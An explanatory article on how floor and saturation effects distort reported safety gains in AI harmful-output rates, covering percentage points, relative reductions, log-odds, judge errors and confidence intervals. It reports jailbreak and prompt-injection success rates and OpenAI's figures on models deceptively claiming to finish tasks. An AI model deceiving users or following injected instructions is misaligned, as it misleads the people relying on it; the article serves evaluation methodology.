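# Floor and saturation effects in harmful-output rates, and how they distort measured safety gains

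## Harmful-output rates and what happens to them near zero

A harmful-output rate is the share of test cases in which an AI model produces output that the test counts as harmful. Developers use it to judge safety methods by running the same test before and after a change, such as extra training or a new filter, and reporting how far the rate fell. Suppose a method lowers the rate from 2% to 1% on a test of 100 prompts, so that one response is harmful instead of two. The developer can truthfully report either that the rate fell by one percentage point or that the method halved harmful outputs. Most people would think the halving was a much larger improvement, and neither description includes the fact that only one fewer response was harmful.

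Rates this low are no longer unusual. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests of new models, put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4% in November 2026 on attacks that sought help with chemical weapons. A developer starting from that rate can lower it by at most 1.4 percentage points.

### How a test produces the rate

To measure a harmful-output rate, a tester collects a set of prompts or scenarios, makes one or more attempts at each, has a judge label every output as harmful or harmless, and counts the harmful ones. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, was a very simple test of this kind. Ten full-time red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) supplied 1,000 prompts. Scale AI sorted each model's responses into "not harmful", "low harm" and "high harm", and ranked the models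 by their number of high-harm responses, so 20 such responses would be a rate of 2%. If Scale AI had also counted low-harm responses, each model's rate would have stayed the same or risen, even though the model itself had not changed.

Measured rates also depend on the judge, which makes mistakes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then as jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. An ensemble of language models judged each response, scoring it from 0 to 2 on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and from 0 to 2 on whether it gave practical help. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale made the response a violation. Compared with human labels, this judge passed 16.4% of the harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of the harmless ones. Those error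 rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge that flagged 37.9% of harmless responses would never give a rate below 37.9%, and the measured rate under attack was 18.65%. But when the true rate is near zero, even a much smaller error distorts the measurement. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 100, a model that never fails will have a measured rate of about 1%.

Different judges can also give very different success rates for the same attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small open models (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, 2026). Keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, gave a rate of 96.0%. A language model following a written scoring guide gave 2.7%. When the researchers read the 50 final responses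 from one of the models, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, so the keyword rate was far too high in this case.

### One fact under several names

When the test cases are deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, the harmful-output rate is usually called the attack success rate. Some developers report the share of harmless responses instead. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives a harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful prompts to which the response "did not facilitate the requested harm". (A system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model.) OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has a metric called not_unsafe that works the same way. A harmless response rate of 99% is equivalent to a harmful-output rate of 1%, but the choice of metric affects how large an improvement seems. Going from 98%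 to 99% harmless sounds minor, while describing the same change as going from 2% to 1% harmful makes it sound like the problem has been halved.

A more serious ambiguity is what the tester counts. An attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, while a scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Maple and colleagues use "attack success rate" for a share of responses, but Nguyen and colleagues use it for the share of requests on which any response succeeded.

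The gap between the two can be very wide when rates are low. In Anthropic's tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while it works), an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded in coding environments and 0.54% succeeded when the model was operating a computer through its graphical interface. The successful coding attacks were spread over 13 of 40 scenarios, while the successful computer-use attacks all fell in one scenario out of 14. An engineer could perhaps patch the computer-use weakness by studying that one scenario, but the coding weakness would be harder to patch.

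Repetition alone can also turn a tiny rate into a large one. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are rarely independent, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast. Still, an attack success rate of 1% is incomplete without its unit. Gray Swan states the unit for its chemical-weapons figures, which give the chance of a break within one attempt.

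### Compressed differences and inflated reductions

A fall from 2% to 1% can be reported as an absolute or a relative reduction. The absolute reduction is the old rate minus the new one, which here is one percentage point. The relative reduction is the absolute reduction divided by the old rate, which here is 50%.

Near zero, absolute reductions shrink because there is no room for them. A method that halves a rate of 40% gains 20 points. The same halving from 2% gains one, and even a perfect method could gain no more than two. Relative reductions have the opposite trouble, since the number underneath the division is tiny. Had the improved model in the 100-prompt example failed on no prompts instead of one, the reduction would have been 100%, and had it failed on two, there would have been none. A single label moves the headline by 50 percentage points. (Statisticians also have a third scale,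 the log-odds, which has no floor.)

Both effects are easy to find in published system cards. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) compares Claude Opus 4.1 with its predecessor on harmful requests, and OpenAI's card compares gpt-5-thinking with the older o3 on known jailbreaks. The table restates both cards' scores as harmful-output rates.

| Comparison | Source | Old and new rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Developer's wording |
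|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, harmful requests | Anthropic | 2.73% to 1.24% | 1.49 points | 55% | "slight improvements" |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking, jailbreaks on non-violent crime | OpenAI | 1.5% to 0.5% | 1.0 point | 67% | "on par" |
| o3 to gpt-5-thinking, jailbreaks on violence | OpenAI | 0.8% to 0.1% | 0.7 points | 88% | "on par" |

To their credit, neither company advertised the relative figure, but their modest wording may understate the Opus result. Anthropic's margins of error for the two models are 0.43 and 0.29 points, much smaller than the 1.49-point difference between them. More than half of the failures on that test probably did go away, so "slight" is a fair description only if the change is measured in points.

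In the computer-use test with extended thinking off, Opus 5's attempt-level attack success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43% after the addition of a safeguard that screens incoming material. This is a relative increase of about a tenth, but it amounts to one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic calls indistinguishable from noise.

### Floor effects and saturation

Differences can be hard to express, and a test can also stop showing them. A floor effect is the loss of measurable difference when scores cluster near the lowest possible value. If one method brings a model's true harmful-output rate to 0.5% and another brings it to 0.1%, the second rate is one-fifth as high, but on 100 prompts both will most often score zero. If the test measures the rate of harmless responses instead, the same loss occurs near the top of the scale and is called a ceiling effect.

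A benchmark is saturated when the systems being compared score so close to the best possible value that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for saturation. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the highest level the benchmark appears to allow. They use the term stagnation when only the first condition holds. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks showed saturation. The 60 benchmarks cover areas such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and factuality, so the figure is evidence about benchmarks in general and only indirectly about safety tests.

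Anthropic's child-safety results for Opus 5 seem to include both a saturated test and one that leaves plenty of room above the scores but still doesn't separate the models. On single harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model), four of the five Claude models compared scored 100% harmless and the fifth scored 99.95%. Anthropic describes this test as saturated. In longer conversations, where a simulated user steers gradually towards harm, the same five models behaved appropriately throughout in 86% to 89% of cases, with margins of error of three to five points.

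Whether a test is saturated depends on which models are being compared. On OpenAI's jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, gpt-5-thinking had a harmful-output rate of 0.5%, while the faster gpt-5-main had a rate of 6.6%. The difference between those two models is easy to see, even though the same prompts barely separate gpt-5-thinking from o3. OpenAI gave up on a different test, its standard set of requests for disallowed content, because it was too saturated to show incremental changes in safety.

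### What a rate near zero can mean

A score of 1%, or of zero, has at least three possible explanations, and the number alone cannot tell them apart.

The model may really be safe in this respect. Akhtar and colleagues note that if a saturated benchmark was a valid measure, the task may count as solved. But that safety may not extend to other settings. VentureBeat, reporting on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, describes a prompt-injection attack that failed in all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, with extended thinking and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Even the zero in coding may not have reflected safety. In Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Opus 4.8, a later model, 7.03% of attempts succeeded in coding environments, again with extended thinking and no safeguards. This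 proves nothing about Opus 4.6, since the models differ and the attacks probably do too, but it is a reason to be cautious about treating the earlier zero as evidence of safety.

A low rate may also mean that the test is too easy. Maple and colleagues gave eight models 24 plainly worded requests about violent crime, and 1.56% of the responses (3 of 192) were harmful. When they reworked the same requests as jailbreaks, the rate was 16.67%. Part of that difference comes from how the researchers chose the requests, because they favoured ones that most models had answered safely in an earlier screening, which helped keep the plain rate low. Even so, the plain rate alone would have given a badly mistaken idea of how these models respond to jailbreaks.

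The third possibility is that the tester ran too few cases. A model that fails on 1% of prompts has more than a one in three chance of showing no failures on a random set of 100, so reports have to give the number of prompts along with the rate. Too few attempts at each prompt can also hide failures. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak, and its attack success rate was zero under all three of their judges. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, without changing the wording, the rate rose to 50% under the judge that used a written scoring guide. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, and picking one response out of 100 gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. But the original zero would hold only if the judge were wrong about all 25 requests it counted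 as successes.

### Why refusals belong beside the score

A model that refuses every request also scores zero, and Maple and colleagues call such a system "vacuously safe". They also point out that a developer can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is innocent. Three of their eight models had lower harmful-output rates under attack than on plain requests. They could not tell whether the cause was real robustness, refusals triggered by the form of the prompt, a failure to understand the disguised request, or the judge's scoring.

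For this reason a harmful-output rate should be read alongside the refusal rate on harmless requests, which Anthropic calls the over-refusal rate. The Opus 5 card shows how much this second rate can change the picture. On the consumer site claude.ai, Claude Sonnet 5 had the best harmless response rate of the models listed, 99.20%, against 98.54% for Opus 5. The corresponding harmful-output rates are 0.80% and 1.46%, so Sonnet 5 produced a little over half as many harmful responses. It also refused 1.54% of harmless requests, against 0.47% for Opus 5. Which model is better depends on how serious a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal, which varies by use. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, so a model can't score best through refusals alone, though any single index builds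 in one choice about how to weigh the two.

Floor effects can also appear in refusal rates. The rate of needless refusals rose from 0.05% for Opus 4 to 0.08% for Opus 4.1, a 60% relative increase. But the margins of error were 0.07 and 0.09 percentage points, each larger than the change, and Anthropic reasonably called the two models comparable.

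## Choosing between percentage points, relative reductions and odds

Reporting gains in percentage points can make a safety method look much weaker on the safer of two models, even when it works equally well on both. Log-odds make this distortion easy to see.

The odds of harm are the harmful-output rate p divided by 1 − p. A rate of 20% gives odds of 0.25, or one harmful output for every four harmless ones. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a rate of 50%, about −3.9 at 2% and about −6.2 at 0.2%, and they fall without limit as the rate approaches zero.

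If a method lowers the log-odds by the same small amount on every model, a harmful-output rate p falls by roughly p(1 − p) times that amount, because p(1 − p) is the slope of the curve that converts log-odds into rates. That slope is 0.25 at a rate of 50%, about 0.02 at 2% and about 0.002 at 0.2%. The same shift therefore takes about 13 times as many percentage points off a rate of 50% as off a rate of 2%.

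The approximation gets worse for larger shifts, which are better calculated directly. Lowering the log-odds by 1 multiplies the odds by 1/e, or about 0.37. A rate of 10% has odds of 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 0.37 gives 0.041, which is a rate of 3.9%. The table repeats this calculation for four starting rates.

| Old rate | New rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
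| 50% | 26.9% | 23.1 points | 46% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 6.1 points | 61% |
| 2% | 0.75% | 1.25 points | 63% |
| 0.2% | 0.07% | 0.13 points | 63% |

As the starting rate falls, the absolute reduction shrinks from 23 points to 0.13 points, while the relative reduction rises from 46% to 63% and then levels off. It levels off because odds and rates are nearly equal when rates are low (a rate of 2% has odds of 0.0204), so multiplying the odds by 0.37 multiplies the rate by almost the same factor. Someone comparing rates below about 5% can therefore ignore log-odds, since the relative reduction gives nearly the same information.

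### Does a method really shift the log-odds by a constant?

Many methods probably violate the assumption of a constant shift in log-odds. A filter that catches 63% of harmful outputs would cut every rate by 63%. It would lower a rate of 50% to 18.5%, while a constant shift would give 26.9%. It would lower a rate of 2% to 0.74%, which no realistic test could tell apart from the 0.75% a constant shift would give. To find out which description fits a method, a developer has to try it on models or sets of prompts with very different starting rates, including some high ones, and check whether the log-odds fall by the same amount each time.

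OpenAI's deception results for GPT-5 allow a rough check of this kind. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when it could not complete a task and compared it with o3 in three tests that encourage false claims. The tests involved coding tasks, browsing with broken tools, and questions about missing images. OpenAI also ran a monitor over both models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use.

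| Setting | Deception rate, o3 to gpt-5-thinking | Relative reduction | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87% to 9% | 90% | −4.2 |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% to 11% | 82% | −2.5 |
| Coding tasks | 47% to 17% | 64% | −1.5 |
| Representative conversations | 4.8% to 2.1% | 56% | −0.9 |

The shifts in the last column are not constant. They vary more than fourfold and are largest where o3 did worst. This evidence is limited because the two models differ in much more than their honesty training, and because OpenAI had built training environments similar to some of the tests. Still, it is a reason to distrust predictions about ordinary use that assume the shift measured on a hard test also applies there. For example, applying the missing-images shift to o3's 4.8% deception rate in representative conversations would predict a rate of 0.07%, but the monitor found 2.1%.

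A method can shift the log-odds of a harmful response by the same amount on every prompt and still barely change the overall rate. Suppose that in a test of 100 prompts, 98 never produce a harmful response and two produce one 99% of the time, for an overall rate of 1.98%. Lowering the log-odds of those two prompts by 1 reduces their rate to 97.3% and the overall rate to 1.95%, whereas lowering the log-odds of the overall rate by 1 would reduce it to about 0.75%. In tests near the floor, a few prompts may often cause most of the failures. In Anthropic's computer-use test, for example, one scenario out of 14 accounted for every successful attack. A developer can check for this by running each prompt repeatedly and looking at its individual rate.

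### Methods that change places

Comparisons between methods get harder when developers test them from different baselines. Consider three invented methods, each tested on a different model.

| Method | Old and new rate | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% to 12% | 8 points | 40% | −0.61 |
| B | 2% to 0.8% | 1.2 points | 60% | −0.93 |
| C | 80% to 40% | 40 points | 50% | −1.79 |

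From best to worst, the order is C, A, B in percentage points; B, C, A by relative reduction; and C, B, A in log-odds. All three calculations are correct, and a developer who picked the scale after seeing the results could make either B or C rank first.

The choice of unit can change which safety gain looks larger. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model on deliberately difficult conversations. The harmful-output rate fell from 34.7% to 29.4% on threatening harassment and from 9.4% to 4.1% on sexual content involving minors. Both are reductions of 5.3 percentage points, but the first removed 15% of the failures and the second removed 56%. On non-violent illicit activity, the rate fell from 28% to 20%. That gain is larger than the one on sexual content involving minors in percentage points (8 against 5.3), but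 smaller as a relative reduction (29% against 56%).

Psychologists have long known about this problem. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a hypothetical experiment in which people try to remember something for 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The share of correct answers falls over time in both conditions but falls further in one, so a researcher might conclude that people forget faster in that condition. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of time depends on the condition. But the researcher measured correct answers, while the conclusion is about the quality of the information in memory. Loftus drew four curves that could each relate the two. Two preserved the conclusion, the third implied that people forgot equally fast in both conditions, and the fourth reversed the conclusion.

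The claim that safety training works better on one model than on another is also an interaction. A method that lowers one model's rate from 50% to 26.9% and another's from 2% to 0.75% works better on the first model in percentage points, better on the second by relative reduction and equally well on both in log-odds. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) warn in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that interactions of this sort do not support unambiguous conclusions about the underlying process. In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan list yes-or-no outcomes and scales with floors or ceilings among the situations where the problem arises. Both apply to harmful-output rates, which summarize yes-or-no outcomes and cannot go below 0% or above 100%.

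One kind of interaction does not depend on the choice of scale. If a method lowers one rate and raises another, it does so on any scale that keeps the scores in order. OpenAI's October update lowered the harmful-output rate in 12 of 13 content categories and raised it in the other, extremism, from 6.7% to 7.5%. The extremism result is worse on any such scale, although the difference is small enough that it may be noise.

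How far Loftus's argument applies to safety depends on why someone wants the number. Loftus assumes that a measured probability matters only for what it reveals about an underlying quantity. That is reasonable in memory research, where the correct answers don't matter in themselves. Harmful outputs do, so a developer can count how many a method prevented without a theory of the model's underlying tendencies. The argument becomes relevant when the developer claims that the method works better on one model than on another, or that it would work just as well on a third.

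### The case for each scale

Percentage points are the right unit for the total harm avoided. On a million harmful requests, method A prevents 80,000 harmful outputs and method B prevents 12,000. A company that can afford only one method should choose A, even though B has the better relative reduction, if the two models receive equally many such requests and the harms are equally serious. The same comparison can be expressed with a measure from medicine, the number needed to treat, which is one divided by the absolute reduction. It is 12.5 for A and about 83 for B, so B has to handle about 83 harmful requests to prevent one harmful output.

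Test prompts are usually much harder than ordinary ones, so this calculation may not hold in real use. The old rate there may have been far below 8%, which would make a fall of eight points impossible.

If users make ten million harmful requests, a fall from 2% to 1% prevents 100,000 harmful outputs. Advocates of the relative reduction often point out that millions of people use these systems, but the 100,000 is the absolute reduction multiplied by the number of requests. The relative reduction is useful because it needs no traffic figures, which outsiders rarely have. It shows that harmful outputs halved, however many there were. It may also carry over from a test to real use better than percentage points do, if the method removes a similar share of failures in both. The deception results suggest some caution, since the share was 90% in the missing-images test and 56% in representative conversations.

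The case for using the relative reduction is stronger when someone is attacking the model on purpose. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. A fall from 2% to 1% doubles that number from 50 to 100, while a fall from 50% to 49%, also one point, raises it from 2 to 2.04. How much the doubling matters depends on the effort each attempt takes. A person typing prompts by hand might give up before the hundredth try, but someone running a script would barely notice the difference.

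Log-odds are most useful for comparing methods when some of the baselines are high. The size of a change in log-odds is also the same whether a developer counts failures or successes. Going from 2% to 1% harmful, or equivalently from 98% to 99% harmless, is a shift of 0.70. But few readers have a feel for how large that is, and log-odds are undefined when a model has no failures.

Since no scale suits every purpose, developers help readers most by reporting both the old rate and the new rate. Readers can calculate all three measures from these, but they can't recover the two rates from any one measure.

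### What medicine has learned about readers

Akl, Oxman and colleagues (2011) reviewed health research on how people respond to these formats in *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions*, a Cochrane systematic review. They concluded that a relative reduction may seem larger to readers than an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat, and is more likely to persuade them. They were uncertain whether it helps people make decisions that fit their own values, and warned that it could lead to misinterpretation.

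The choice of measure can greatly change how people judge the same result. *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when its benefit was described in relative terms, compared with 15% when it was described in absolute terms. In another study, 94% of doctors agreed that a drug was effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, and 68% agreed when they saw the same result as a fall of two percentage points.

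Farmer and colleagues ran their own experiment on the BBC News website, where readers saw one of two versions of a story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version said that eating mushrooms lowered the chance of impairment by 50%, and the other said it lowered the chance from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. The researchers asked some of the readers who had seen only "50%" to estimate the two underlying risks. Their median guesses were very close, at 17 and 9 in 100, but individual readers were often far off, with a median error of 11 percentage points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower one. Readers who had seen both risks only had to remember them, and their median error was zero. Including the absolute risks did not make the story seem harder to understand or less interesting.

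The comparison is a little unfair, because one group was guessing and the other was remembering, and about 80% of the participants had a university degree. But it shows how much information a bare ratio leaves out. Readers filled the gap with their own idea of how common cognitive impairment is. Most people know much less about how often a chatbot produces harmful output, so their guesses about what a "50% reduction in harmful responses" means are likely to be worse.

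Absolute numbers are also often misunderstood. *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding* (Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues, 2024) described an imaginary treatment for gum disease to 101 dentists. Without it, 4 patients in 100 would lose several teeth. With it, 3 would, and with antibiotics added, 2 would. The treatment helps one patient in 100, or two with antibiotics. Only 31% of the dentists given absolute numbers got both answers right, compared with 25% of those given relative reductions. Severe overestimates, of 20 patients or more, were more common with relative reductions (69% against 45%). Contrary to the usual finding, the dentists given absolute numbers rated the treatment as more effective.

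Many of the dentists in that trial who saw absolute numbers answered 97 and 98. They wrongly credited the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth, including the 96 who would have kept them anyway. A reader of a system card could easily make the same mistake. If a filter raises a model's harmless response rate from 98% to 99%, it adds one harmless response in every 100, and the model would have produced the other 98 without it.

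*Laypersons' understanding of relative risk reductions* found that respondents were largely insensitive to the size of a relative reduction, even when they also saw the baseline risk. By contrast, *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a trial on decisions about statins, cites a review in which people judged a treatment's effect more accurately when they saw the percentage of patients affected with and without it. The CONSORT guidelines, which many medical journals expect randomised trial reports to follow, recommend giving both absolute and relative effect sizes for yes-or-no outcomes.

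AI developers could adopt this rule without extra testing. For method B, a report could read: "Harmful outputs fell from 20 in 1,000 prompts to 8 in 1,000, a reduction of 1.2 percentage points, or 60%."

### How OpenAI has described its own gains

OpenAI has used both scales, sometimes within one document. The GPT-5 card compares o3 with gpt-5-thinking on known jailbreaks in four categories of prompt, and it compares the company's faster models on the same categories.

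| Jailbreak prompts about | o3 to gpt-5-thinking | Relative change | GPT-4o to gpt-5-main | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 1.5% to 0.5% | −67% | 6.3% to 6.6% | +5% |
| Violence | 0.8% to 0.1% | −88% | 4.5% to 5.2% | +16% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.5% to 0.1% | −80% | 1.9% to 2.2% | +16% |
| Sexual content | 0.9% to 0.5% | −44% | 3.9% to 3.3% | −15% |

OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking as "on par" with o3 and gpt-5-main as "close to parity" with GPT-4o. These descriptions are fair in percentage points, since no rate changed by more than one point. By ratio, however, gpt-5-thinking had far fewer failures than o3 in every category, while gpt-5-main had slightly more than GPT-4o in three of the four categories. OpenAI may have been cautious because it thought differences this small could be noise, but it does not say so in its comment on the jailbreak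 results.

Other parts of the card use ratios. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate, the percentage of factual claims that contain errors, was 65% smaller than o3's, and that its responses to difficult health conversations had an eighth as many hallucinations. The card therefore treats a 65% reduction in factual errors as a headline result but describes a 67% reduction in successful jailbreaks as "on par". On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking's hallucination rate was 40%, compared with 46% for o3. OpenAI called this a slight improvement, although in percentage points it is six times the largest gain on jailbreaks. Each description may be defensible by itself, but readers can't rely on the card's wording to compare gains.

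In representative conversations, the rate of responses flagged for deception fell by 2.7 points, or 56%, to 2.1%. The monitor was still flagging about one response in 48, and OpenAI called it "concerning" that its models might still deceive users in a small fraction of interactions. Readers can't work out the remaining rate from either reduction alone, which is another reason to report it.

The most prominent relative reduction comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which announced that an update had reduced responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The estimated reductions were 65% for severe mental health symptoms, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI does not give the rates before and after the update for these estimates, so outside readers cannot convert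 them into percentage points. It does give rates for its automated tests, and it gives relative reductions from clinicians who compared the new model's responses with those of GPT-4o.

| Topic | OpenAI's estimate of the relative reduction | Automated tests in the addendum | Clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe mental health symptoms | 65% | 90% (72.7% to 7.4%) | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 95% (49.3% to 2.4%) | 42% |
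| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 47% for intent (12.6% to 6.7%), 44% for instructions (19.5% to 11.0%) | 52% |

The first and third columns count responses that fell short of what OpenAI or the clinicians wanted, while the second counts only content that OpenAI's policies forbid. The clinicians also had an older model as their baseline. Even so, the mental health figure varies strikingly, and can be 39%, 65% or 90% depending on the measurement.

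The 90% figure is probably the least informative about ordinary use. OpenAI built these tests around cases where its existing models were not yet responding ideally, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Choosing cases that the old model handled badly inflates its failure rate, so some of the improvement could appear even if the new model were no better overall.

How many bad responses a 65% reduction prevents depends on how often the old model gave them. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 per million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the old model had mishandled all of them, the update would have prevented 65 bad responses per million messages. If it had mishandled one in ten, the update would have prevented six or seven. The announcement is consistent with either. Even a tiny share can matter, since OpenAI also estimates that 0.15%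 of weekly users, or 1,500 per million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

### AILuminate's grades

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, sends a chatbot prompts from 12 categories of hazard and calculates the percentage of responses that violate its standard. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how this percentage is converted into one of five grades. Four grades use a relative scale, based on the ratio of the chatbot's rate to a reference system's, and only the top grade has an absolute limit. MLCommons still listed the same thresholds in June 2026. The last two columns of the table show the resulting bands for two invented reference rates.

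| Grade | Rule | Reference rate of 2% | Reference rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below about 0.1% violating | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Up to half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% | No room left |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% | Above 0.6% |

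MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard for everyone. A chatbot whose rate stayed at 1.5% would get a Good against a reference of 2%, but would be on the edge of Poor if the reference improved to 0.5%. This grading helps a buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot is keeping up with the field. It is less helpful for deciding whether the chatbot is safe enough to release, which is one of the decisions Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to inform.

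Mixing the two scales would also cause problems near the floor. With a reference rate of 0.2%, no chatbot could be graded Very Good, because the limit for that grade, half the reference rate, would equal the limit for Excellent. With a reference rate of 0.05%, a chatbot that failed on 11 of the 12,000 prompts in the official test would be Excellent, but one that failed on 13 would be only Fair, since its rate would be more than twice the reference. This problem was still distant in 2025, when Ghosh and colleagues set the limit for Excellent at a level no system had reached.

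The judge's mistakes also affect the two scales differently. Ghosh and colleagues designed their automated judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless responses. They are only partly right to argue that, because the reference system's score has the same bias, these errors distort the grades much less than the scores. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the true rates are 1% for a chatbot and 2% for the reference. The measured rates will be about 2% and 3%, so the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and the chatbot drops from Very Good to Good.

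A judge's false flags add nearly the same amount to both rates, so they barely change the difference but pull the ratio towards 1. If the judge misses a fifth of violations, both rates fall by a fifth, which leaves the ratio unchanged but understates the difference. The limit for Excellent is absolute, so no comparison with a reference system offsets these errors. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 500 would keep even a perfect chatbot from getting that grade.

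## Judging whether a near-zero difference is real

Percentage points, relative reductions and log-odds do not account for error in the measured rates. A model that failed on two prompts out of 100 might have failed on none or five if the tester had drawn a different 100 from the same source. Before choosing a scale, a developer needs to check whether chance alone could explain the fall in the rate, and whether the judge's labels are accurate enough to show a fall that small.

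### Intervals that still work near zero

Testers usually express the effect of chance as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The most common method takes the measured rate p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error for n independent prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this method because, by the central limit theorem, an average over many questions follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

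The method breaks down near zero. If the model never fails, p is 0, so the standard error is 0 and the interval has no width, as if the test had proved the model perfect. If the model fails on one, two or three prompts out of 100, the lower end of the interval is negative.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using this formula on small tests. In their simulations of tests with 100 questions, a 95% interval included the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Their true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few were near zero, where the shortfall can be much larger. If a model's true harmful-output rate is 0.1%, a test with 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of producing no failures. The interval then has no width and misses the true rate, so the "95%" interval includes the true rate at most 63% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues warn mainly about tests with fewer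 than a few hundred questions, but near zero the number of failures matters more than the number of prompts, and even 1,000 prompts can be too few.

Two better methods are nearly as easy to use. For the Wilson interval, a tester takes each possible true rate, calculates the standard error from that rate instead of the measured one, and keeps the rate if the measurement lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The ends of the interval are

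(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For two failures in 100 prompts, this gives 3.8% plus or minus 3.2 points, or 0.6% to 7.0%. The lower end stays above zero because the interval is centred above the measured 2%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities. If a test finds two failures, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate that would produce two or fewer failures 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate that would produce two or more 2.5% of the time. The interval includes the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson intervals, or Bayesian intervals that initially treat all rates as equally likely.

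| Failures in 100 prompts | Plus-or-minus interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| 1 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0.2% to 7.0% |

### What a test with no failures rules out

If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it has no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.00. Since ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small, the upper limit is about 3/n.

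This is the rule of three, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a zero complication rate in more than 30 patients. For 100 prompts, the rule gives an upper limit of 3%. The table's limits are higher because its intervals split the 5% error between both ends, while the rule puts it all on one side.

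Showing that a rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000, and below 0.01% about 30,000. One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/n, so a tester who expects a single failure needs about 4,700 trials to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

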